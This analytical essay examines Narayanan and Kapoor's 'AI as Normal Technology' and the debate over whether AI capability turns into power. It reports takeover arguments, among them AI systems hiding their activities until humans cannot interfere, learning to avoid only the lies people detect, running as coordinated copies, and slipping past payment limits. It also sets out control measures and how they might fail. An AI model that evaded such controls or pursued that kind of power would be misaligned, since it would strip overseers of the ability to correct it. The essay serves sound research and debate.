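# Capability and power in "AI as Normal Technology"

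## What do Narayanan and Kapoor mean by capability and power?

"AI as Normal Technology" is an essay of about 15,000 words that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes them as a professor and a PhD candidate in computer science at Princeton. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that changed a great deal over decades as people and organisations learned to use them. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how society should treat it. They present the essay as a statement of their worldview and don't reply to critics point by point. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated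 the thesis and announced a book for 2027. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation with much the same outlook.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the view of AI as a potential superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the current version of that view into three claims: AI systems will automate most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years; the resulting feedback loop (recursive self-improvement) will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task; and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Many people who hold the view fear a takeover, in which AI systems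 gain enough power that humans can no longer correct or stop them. The best-known scenario of this kind, "AI 2027", happened to come out two weeks before the essay, and readers have since treated the two as rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear of takeover in Part II, where they distinguish what an AI system can do from its ability to change the world.

### From intelligence to power

In Part II, Narayanan and Kapoor raise two objections to a familiar picture in writing about AI risk, which ranks species on a line by intelligence and shows a self-improving AI passing them all. They argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence for comparing species, let alone a way to measure it on one dimension. They also argue that even a sound measure would miss what matters for AI's effects on the world, which is power, "the ability to modify one's environment". They propose to unpack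 intelligence into capability and power, but they define only power. They use "capability" in its ordinary sense, as when they write in Part I of new methods that improve AI's capabilities to carry out various tasks. In that sense, a system's capability is what it can do when someone sets it a task, whatever access or authority it has.

Narayanan and Kapoor use humans as their test case. Our distant ancestors differed little from us in biology, yet modern people can change the planet's climate and those ancestors could not. Knowledge, tools and technology account for the difference, so Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to them. In a sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said more directly that learning and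 tools, not biology, limit human performance in the vast majority of tasks. The comparison with our ancestors shows that power can grow enormously while inborn ability stays the same, but it can't show that inborn ability contributes nothing, because it compares humans only with other humans.

"AI as Normal Technology" also uses the two terms inconsistently. A caption attributes human power to "the technology we use to increase our capabilities", so tools increase capability and power is the result. A few lines later, modern humans have "the capability to alter the planet and its climate", which is power in the sense just defined. The inconsistency is understandable, because people keep the tools they pick up, and it is hard to say where a person's capability stops and their power begins. The line is easier to draw for an AI system, which gets its tools from whoever puts it to use. Taken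 literally, though, the caption means that humans became powerful by increasing their capabilities, and a writer who fears takeover could quote it with approval.

### The two arrows

After setting aside "intelligence", Narayanan and Kapoor restate the fear of takeover as a two-step causal chain, in which rising AI capability leads to AI systems with more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They say it doesn't matter to this chain whether the capabilities are humanlike or superhuman, and they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

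That concession separates Narayanan and Kapoor from people who expect AI progress to stall. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof doesn't require any change to the diagram. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned in the guide that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their thesis, nor should a disappointing product make them less sceptical.

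If AI capability keeps growing, people can still try to prevent it from turning into power, or try to ensure that powerful systems do no harm. "AI as Normal Technology" describes people who hold the superintelligence view as pessimistic about the first option. They expect an arbitrarily capable system to acquire dangerous power somehow, so they focus on the second option through alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor call their own view "precisely the opposite". They doubt that alignment is enough to prevent harm, partly because whether an action is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

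They rely on control, the limits and oversight that keep people in charge of an AI system whether or not it is aligned. They borrow much of it from older branches of engineering, including computer security's rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires. They also list audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset threshold, and designs that let people reverse what a system has done. Some of these measures don't fit the diagram well. Least privilege keeps power away from a system, but a circuit breaker limits a system that already has some, so it acts on the arrow from power to loss of control, alongside alignment. The two camps therefore divide the work less neatly than the diagram suggests, and by November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were describing alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences.

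### Where the limits come from

"Capability is not power" summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but it combines passages that make different points. Their definition of power mentions neither resources nor institutions, so taken alone it would let a system count as powerful through cleverness, if cleverness were enough to change its surroundings. Money, access and authority enter the argument through their discussion of deployment, which means putting an AI system to use with particular tools, data and permissions. In Part I of the essay, they trace both benefits and risks mainly to deployment. In Part III, they expect an organisation to grant a system access to consequential decisions only after seeing it perform reliably in minor matters, with financial controls and safety regulations as further protection.

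Narayanan and Kapoor make the general statement in the guide, where they write that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot overcome them just by improving its own design. The word "are" makes this a factual claim, which could turn out to be false or stop being true, and "should be" adds that people ought to keep it true.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since qualified their emphasis on deployment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. Their definition of power still applies, because a model under test has whatever power its test machine gives it, including any internet access, even if no one considers the model deployed.

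An invented example shows how a model's power can grow while its capability stays the same. A firm uses one AI model, unchanged, in three arrangements. At first, the model has no tools. An accountant pastes in some invoices, and the model replies that two of them look like duplicates. It can change the text on a screen and, through that text, what the accountant believes. Later, the firm gives the model read access to its accounts. The model can now find duplicates that nobody pasted in, but it still cannot change an entry. Finally, the firm lets the model pay invoices up to a total of £2,000 a day. The bank's software enforces the limit, and a manager checks the ledger every 30 days. The model would get the same score on an accountancy exam in all three arrangements, so its capability hasn't changed, but its power has grown from producing text to spending the firm's money.

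The figures show the appeal of external limits. If the model misbehaves as badly as it can from the day after a check, the firm pays out at most 30 × £2,000 = £60,000 before the manager looks again. The firm could switch to a far more capable model without raising that maximum, provided that the bank's limit holds and the manager can still make sense of the ledger.

Read access is hard to classify under the definition. It doesn't let the model modify anything directly, but a model that knows the firm's finances could mislead the owners more effectively or pass their secrets to someone who asks. The definition doesn't exclude effects that happen through people, and a list of permissions measures those effects poorly.

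### Is intelligence like size?

Scott Alexander, one of the writers behind "AI 2027", defends the concept of intelligence in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He borrows from "On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines", a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that turns the usual objections to superintelligence against the idea that a machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define across species. For example, it is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a man. If size means weight, a hot-air balloon may have negative size, and if it means volume, someone has to decide how to count hollow objects. These problems matter in a few odd cases, but a jumbo jet is still clearly larger than a person. Alexander thinks of intelligence in the same way. Whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein has no meaningful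 answer, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. In a world that had only ever held tree shrews, it would be worth discussing Mozart's approaching arrival as the arrival of something smarter.

The parody is a good reply to the complaint about measurement. A jumbo jet exceeds a person in length, mass and volume, so nobody needs a formula for weighing these against each other to call it bigger. Likewise, no single scale is needed to compare people with a system that beats the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, which is how Williams describes superintelligence. The parody does not address the complaint that power matters more than intelligence for AI's effects on the world. Alexander is unsure how much the disagreement depends on the definition, since Narayanan and Kapoor go on to discuss dangerously capable systems anyway. He writes that even if true superintelligence were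 impossible, humanity would still face systems that are as capable as its brightest members, run many times faster and can be mass-produced.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it is a mistake to compare a machine by itself with a person without tools. People use tools and AI is one of them, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. Alexander had argued that nothing fixes the ceiling of ability at the human level, because evolution on the savanna never selected for perfect forecasts and each genius is eventually surpassed by another with better methods. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human performance keeps changing but argue that this supports their own view, because an advance in AI often raises what people can do as well as what machines can do. Narayanan's 2026 keynote describes a race between people with AI and AI systems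 acting alone. He thinks people can ensure that they win, and he calls the result he hopes for "co-superintelligence".

How reassuring this comparison is depends on what the person adds. A human with an AI can always do as well as the AI by deferring to it, but then the human decides nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than that. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, because speed alone seldom determines the outcome, and they make specific predictions about forecasting and persuasion. Their comparison also assumes that the AI on the human side is really helping. Alexander argues that if the defender's AI and the attacker's AI are both misaligned, there is no defence. People using AI are the right comparison as long as they can trust or check its help, so the argument again depends on control.

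### Different things can still be cause and effect

The bookkeeping example shows that capability and power are different properties, since one can change while the other stays fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor also need a causal claim, that people can stop the growth of AI capability from turning into power beyond their control, and this does not follow from the conceptual distinction. Wealth and political influence are also different, and many rich people have no influence. Wealth can still buy influence, which is why countries that want to keep the two separate regulate campaign money. The essay's diagram allows for AI capability to lead to power in the same way, because its first arrow runs from capability to power.

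In the example, the payment limit held because the bank's software enforced it. A more capable model might find a flaw in that software, or it might do the job so well that the finance director raises the limit to £50,000 and cancels the monthly check. The definitions don't determine how likely either event is. The probability of a takeover depends on how well outside limits hold against very capable systems and how freely people give those systems access.

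## Could an AI system take power that nobody gave it?

People who fear an AI takeover worry that AI systems will gain power their owners never meant them to have. In the bookkeeping example, this would happen if the model found a way past the bank's £2,000 limit, but not if a finance director chose to raise it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this fear in *Superintelligence* (2014).

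### The argument in steps

Bostrom argues that intelligent systems can help to improve their own abilities, so progress may become very fast, and the first superintelligence could gain a decisive lead over every rival. He also argues that almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence (the orthogonality thesis), so nothing guarantees that a superintelligence would have a humane one. Staying in operation and gathering resources would help it achieve almost any goal (instrumental convergence).

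These claims don't imply a catastrophe, because a system might seek the world's resources and fail to get them. The argument needs a further premise, which the philosopher Gregor Betz labels "Superpower" in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). The premise is that an early superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on earth, including humans, under its control. Physical means are already power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, so the premise assumes what they doubt.

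A later version of the argument doesn't need AI progress to be sudden, or a single system to rule the world. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides it into six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion.
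2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
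6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute step 5. If Carlsmith's other five original probabilities stay the same, the product is 13% if step 5 is certain and 0.5% if it has a 4% chance.

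The wording of step 1 also matters, because Carlsmith defines advanced capability through tasks that, when someone does them very well, "grant significant power in today's world". Excellent strategists and engineers gain power partly because other people hire them, fund them and follow their advice. The two sides disagree about whether an AI system could gain power without that cooperation.

Carlsmith calls step 5, the move from seeking power to getting it, "non-trivial", and writes that success depends both on how capable a system is and on how strong the constraints and opposition are. For this he cites Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which separates "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". Writers on AI risk had therefore drawn much the same distinction six years before Narayanan and Kapoor. Carlsmith also questions the popular analogy that humans control the fate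 of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt step 5 because they think people can keep a system in check without first settling whether it is aligned. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute places their methods between two extremes. At one extreme, developers align the model and then leave safety decisions to it. At the other, a person approves every action. Requiring that approval loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins the business.

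Audits, monitoring and least privilege fall in between, because none of them needs a person to watch everything. Fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, do too. For example, the bookkeeping firm's software could refuse any payment that it couldn't match to an order. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The firm could use it to show that no sequence of requests would get more than £2,000 a day out of the payment software. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that simpler and more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones.

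Several of these methods require people to recognise bad behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that control is "much more tractable" if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, especially if worries about superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded. They expect AI capability to keep growing, so their case for control relies on people's abilities growing with it.

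"AI as Normal Technology" puts the main defences downstream, in the systems that an attacker would have to get through. Mail filters, browser protections and staff training work against a phishing email whether a person or an AI wrote it. For biological weapons, the checks would come when someone has to buy materials and suppliers screen orders. According to the paper, the same defences should protect against a misaligned AI system, and AI should strengthen them. Google, for instance, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, and the tools find security flaws that defenders can then fix.

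Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few dangerous systems would get far enough to test such defences. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. This is a good answer to the worry that a system will misunderstand its instructions, but a weaker one to the worry that it will understand them and behave only until it has more to gain by misbehaving. Carlsmith expects early warnings to become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will catch. He notes that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem, and argue that developers have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems.

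"AI as Normal Technology" classes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project reply that covid-19 looked speculative in this sense in early March 2020, and that waiting for certainty was the wrong response. Their reply weakens the case for waiting until a risk has been measured, though it isn't evidence that a takeover is more likely.

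### Would self-improvement make the limits irrelevant?

Alexander and his co-authors accept that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people more time. Writing in 2025, they expected AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and to become so capable that today's judgements about what it can't do would no longer matter. They also don't think the real world puts a fixed limit on how fast AI can develop. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how fast they could learn on real roads. Alexander answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He thinks the delay comes from how inefficiently current systems learn from data, and that this can improve. He adds that AI companies with a superintelligence could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example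 by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that external limits would keep self-improvement from producing a superintelligence. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of curing cancer, which people expect a superintelligence to do. The hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. He also argued that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. It could mean a system that tries many small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, or one that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Some tasks also have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Chaos theory, for instance, rules out precisely forecasting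 the weather on a day one year from now.

The clinical trials are a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure cancer overnight, but a poor reason to doubt that it could seize power, which doesn't require drug approval. According to the guide, the economic and safety arguments don't overlap much, and a reader can accept one set without the other. The trials belong with the economic arguments. The safety arguments depend on people keeping AI systems under control, and a system that had improved itself would be harder to control.

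Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the AI community was "nowhere close" to it. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling it achievable in the lab, though he didn't expect it to lead automatically to superintelligence. He said the framework holds "unless and until" some future discontinuity. In November 2026 Williams cited an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably causing most of the current acceleration. Faster progress on benchmarks is still some way from a system that builds its successors unaided, but recursive self-improvement looks less remote than it did when Narayanan and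 Kapoor wrote the footnote.

Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but knows of no decisive argument for their view. He thinks their arguments show, at most, that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, and that the best of those arguments are compatible with the direction the believers predict. He adds that the believers have the better forecasting record on capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well.

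In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give a more mixed verdict on the same scenario. They call Kokotajlo's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he conceded this on a podcast. This is only one scenario, but the pattern fits their view. It supports step 1 of Carlsmith's argument but offers little support for step 5.

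### An adversary with the strength of a state

Alexander's second objection borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides the world's attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing will protect you from the Mossad. Alexander argues that ordinary computer security works only because defenders know for certain that they can trust some of their tools and colleagues, and can assume that attackers won't devote a state's resources to them and that no hacker will overturn the legal order that protects their data. None of this would hold against a hostile superintelligence. Intelligence agencies face enemies of that strength, and they work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal. Alexander concludes that it is better to avoid having such an enemy in the first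 place, which requires alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer no answer to this comparison. In the guide they say only that control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor could have replied that the Mossad is dangerous largely because a state gives it money, staff, equipment and legal cover. Without these, its officers would be talented people with very little reach. The comparison therefore assumes an adversary that already has great power and doesn't explain how an AI system would get it. Intelligence agencies also don't rely on loyalty alone. They apply least privilege by restricting even trusted officers to what they need to know. Still, Alexander is right that a defence good enough for criminals may fail against something far more skilled than the engineers who built it, and the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor propose have mostly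 been used against criminals.

### Many copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022) that takeover doesn't require superintelligence. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies with a shared aim of disempowering humanity would be dangerous even if none were cleverer than a capable person. Carlsmith adds that copies might coordinate and share information much better than groups of humans do.

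This objection relies on the number of copies instead of the superior ability that Bostrom relies on, so it avoids the argument that people with AI will keep pace with AI alone. But the copies need computers, so their number also depends on something outside the system. Carlsmith observes that chip factories cost billions of dollars and that other users in an AI-driven economy would want the same computers. He also doubts that a system able to beat the best individual workers would necessarily beat the best human organisations, which would have good technology of their own, including aligned AI.

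Narayanan and Kapoor don't address the argument from numbers. They mention an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself, but they treat it as a case of misalignment and rely on downstream defences to contain it. But Karnofsky's copies wouldn't need to escape, because companies would run them deliberately to do work. Limits on each copy would then not be enough. If the bookkeeping model's supplier ran 1,000 copies for 1,000 firms, each with a daily limit of £2,000, the copies could together move £2 million a day, and each manager would see only one ledger.

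### A mind confined to computers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence wouldn't need a body to have a large effect on the physical world. With an internet connection, they say, it could acquire money, human helpers and, through them, equipment. Carlsmith lists similar routes but attaches conditions to them. How much money a system can get depends on its starting position and its competitors. How useful its hacking skills are depends on the defences of the time. Automated factories would be easier to take over than factories that need human workers, so the danger grows as people automate more of the economy.

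A system would also need to avoid notice. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book, argues that a superintelligence would have reason to hide its activities until humans could no longer interfere. This implies that human interference could still work before then. Carlsmith points out that large-scale research and manufacturing are hard to hide, though he thinks a system might at some stage operate in the open with human support.

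The essay came out five months before the book. Its closest answer to the book, apart from financial controls and safety regulations, is a prediction that AI won't greatly outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if that prediction is correct, an AI system could get human help without persuasion, for example by hiring a courier at the going rate.

### Physical delays and human rules

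Narayanan and Kapoor treat physical delays and rules that people enforce as one kind of external limit. A clinical trial involves both. Researchers who want to know whether a drug harms patients after five years have to wait five years, however intelligent they are. But a government can change the law that forbids a company to sell the drug before the trial is over.

Persuasion can't shorten a physical delay, but a capable system may be able to choose a plan that avoids it. Building a chip factory takes years, whereas renting existing computers takes minutes. Rules can cover the quicker routes, and banks, employers and data centres have plenty of them. But rules work only as long as people enforce them, and a capable system can influence those people as well as improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system can't overcome external limits by improving itself, but they leave open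 what the improved system might do next.

Alexander doesn't explain how a superintelligence would get red tape cut. Intelligence and money often fail to change institutions. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. The inertia that hinders reformers would also hinder an AI system that needed the rules to change quickly.

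Delays also make rules more effective, because they give people time to notice a problem and respond. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States. He thinks these responses could well be enough to avert catastrophe. They would work less well if capabilities rose very quickly, or if safe methods were expensive. If safe methods were expensive, a company that skipped them would gain an advantage over one that used them, and the limits on AI systems could lapse without any system attacking them.

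## Would people and institutions hand power to AI?

In the bookkeeping example, the finance director could give the model more power by raising its daily limit to £50,000 and cancelling the monthly check, even if no software failed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will give AI systems more and more to do, but they expect this to happen slowly because organisations try a technology on small tasks before they trust it with large ones.

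### Deployment as a filter

The robot that steals paperclips would fail at the first of these tasks. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call such step-by-step testing "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". They expect it to screen out badly controlled AI, mostly through market forces, because such AI makes too many errors to be good business. They want regulation to cover what the market misses.

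Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry in safety. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. Their sample is small and, as they acknowledge when discussing social media, crashes are unusually easy to blame on a particular company. Researchers still dispute which harms social media's recommendation algorithms cause, and market forces didn't correct the companies, while regulators acted slowly. Handing decisions to AI could resemble either case, because some errors, such as a wrong payment, appear in a company's records, while a slow change in the kind of person it hires may not be recorded anywhere.

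The essay also describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode to explain why cautious organisations are slow to adopt complex models. It also shows that a bad system can pass its tests and reach patients before its flaws are caught. Catching them that late may be good enough when people can undo the damage.

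Even a perfect filter of this kind would stop only unreliable systems. If a model keeps the books without error for two years, the finance director has good reason to raise its limit.

### The fastest adopters

Alexander argues, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious organisations, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. His example is the social network X, which had just released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The paperclip robot argument assumes that the robot's owners would be stricter than this. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, as they do for earlier chatbot failures, that posting is a minor task.

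Alexander also thinks that general-purpose chatbots avoid the usual gatekeepers. Before a hospital can use a sepsis tool, its managers have to hold meetings, sign a contract and train the staff, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. In one survey he cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". Companies can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

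Alexander's argument depends less on average use, because he and his colleagues are mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and the armed forces. AI companies are skilled users of their own models and face little regulation. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the "AI 2027" scenario.

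Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, and would need a deeper study. That is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out one of Alexander's three groups, perhaps the one to which the filter applies least. Their own comparison with nuclear technology suggests this. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, they argue, but not unsafe nuclear power stations, because accidents would mostly harm the country that had them. More recently, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for access to its most advanced model for "all lawful purposes", which could include autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance. A cautious adopter would have asked for less, though asking for access isn't the same as building such weapons.

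The harm an aggressive adopter of AI can do depends on how much power it has to hand over. An army that carelessly gives an AI system control of its weapons can do more harm than a start-up that gives one control of its bank account. "AI as Normal Technology" concedes that a very large company might cause a catastrophe before the market punished it, and recommends preventing such concentrations of power.

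### What the surveys of doctors measured

The two sides' figures for medicine look hard to reconcile. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that as a doctor he finds the number about right. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

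The 76% matches a poll by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that slightly more than 100 doctors answered, and that only those who already used general-purpose language models could take part. The figure is therefore a share of existing users and doesn't measure how many doctors use chatbots. More than 60% of these users checked drug interactions with a model, more than half used one to support a diagnosis, and 97% said they did some vetting of the output.

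Narayanan and Kapoor's figure comes from the American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025). In November 2024 the association asked 1,183 practising doctors which of 15 uses of AI they incorporated into their practice, and 12 per cent chose "assistive diagnosis". The question didn't mention chatbots or second opinions, so the answer could include specialised software. It could also leave out a doctor who occasionally types a puzzling case into ChatGPT but doesn't count that as part of their practice. The figure may therefore be too low for the use Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, although Alexander's is too high to describe doctors in general.

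By early 2026 the share of doctors using AI for assistive diagnosis had risen to 17%, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The share using it to summarise medical research and standards of care had risen from 13% to 39%. So doctors are taking up AI for diagnosis gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and for research summaries much faster. A doctor who reads only the summary may choose a different treatment because of what it leaves out, even though the doctor still makes the decision. None of these surveys measured how often AI changed a decision.

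Seven in ten doctors in the 2026 survey were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and trainees would lose skills because of AI. If they are right, the next generation of doctors will find it harder to check a model's answers, even though they will have the same formal authority over patients.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a general argument about such losses in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, because they can withhold what these institutions need.

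AI could remove the need for human workers and officials. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI systems has an advantage over one that doesn't, and a government that relies on slower human officials may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it, but as replacements add up, people lose both their wages and their bargaining power. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is the case with some governments that live on oil revenue. People would normally ask the state to correct the economy, but money also influences the state, and the same AI systems may be producing much of the news and culture that shape voters' opinions. Eventually people might be unable to reverse the process, even if no AI system had deceived anyone or broken a rule.

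Power would then pass to AI with the owners' consent, through the first arrow in Narayanan and Kapoor's diagram. The filter would make this easier, because the systems that took over the work would be the ones that had proved reliable. Technical controls would also miss it, because a payment limit or an audit checks only one system, and in this scenario every system stays within its limits.

The argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. If companies need people for that, people keep some bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow social harms, and they count inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the risks that matter most if AI is a normal technology. But they blame people and organisations that use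 AI for their own ends, so in their account somebody still holds power. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners might eventually lose it.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan discussed the extreme case, in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people. He called this future "already dystopian" and said that the consequences for human dignity and democratic government would be catastrophic whether or not the AI was aligned. He was responding to people who ask whether such an AI would be aligned. Treating this future as inevitable and hoping for alignment seemed to him to be against safety. He said that preventing it would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work.

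In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that market forces would be the main reason people stay in control. But market forces might also cause the problem of companies run by AI, if such companies made more money than their competitors. Narayanan hasn't contradicted himself, because the essay presented its thesis from the start as a description, a prediction and a prescription, and the guide calls it "as much a prescription as a prediction". But the prediction and the prescription support different conclusions. There is less to fear if organisations will keep AI under close control out of self-interest. If they will do so only when people win a political fight, then AI capability does tend to turn into power unless someone intervenes, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say.

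The mixture also makes the thesis harder to test. If AI systems were running large companies in 2035, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that society had ignored their advice. That would be a fair reply, since they believe that political choices can produce very different futures, including the one in "AI 2027". Their claim about markets is easier to check. It would be wrong if companies gave AI systems consequential work with little oversight and did better as a result.

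### How reliable are AI agents?

Unreliability currently gives companies a strong reason not to hand power to AI. In the keynote, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of AI agents had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. The underlying study is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan co-wrote. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 research and file-handling tasks in the GAIA benchmark and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

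One of their measures shows how accuracy and reliability can differ. A task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents are both 70% accurate. The first always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and the agent scores 1. The second has a 70% chance of success on every task, so it scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16. An employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the others for people, but would have to check everything the second one did.

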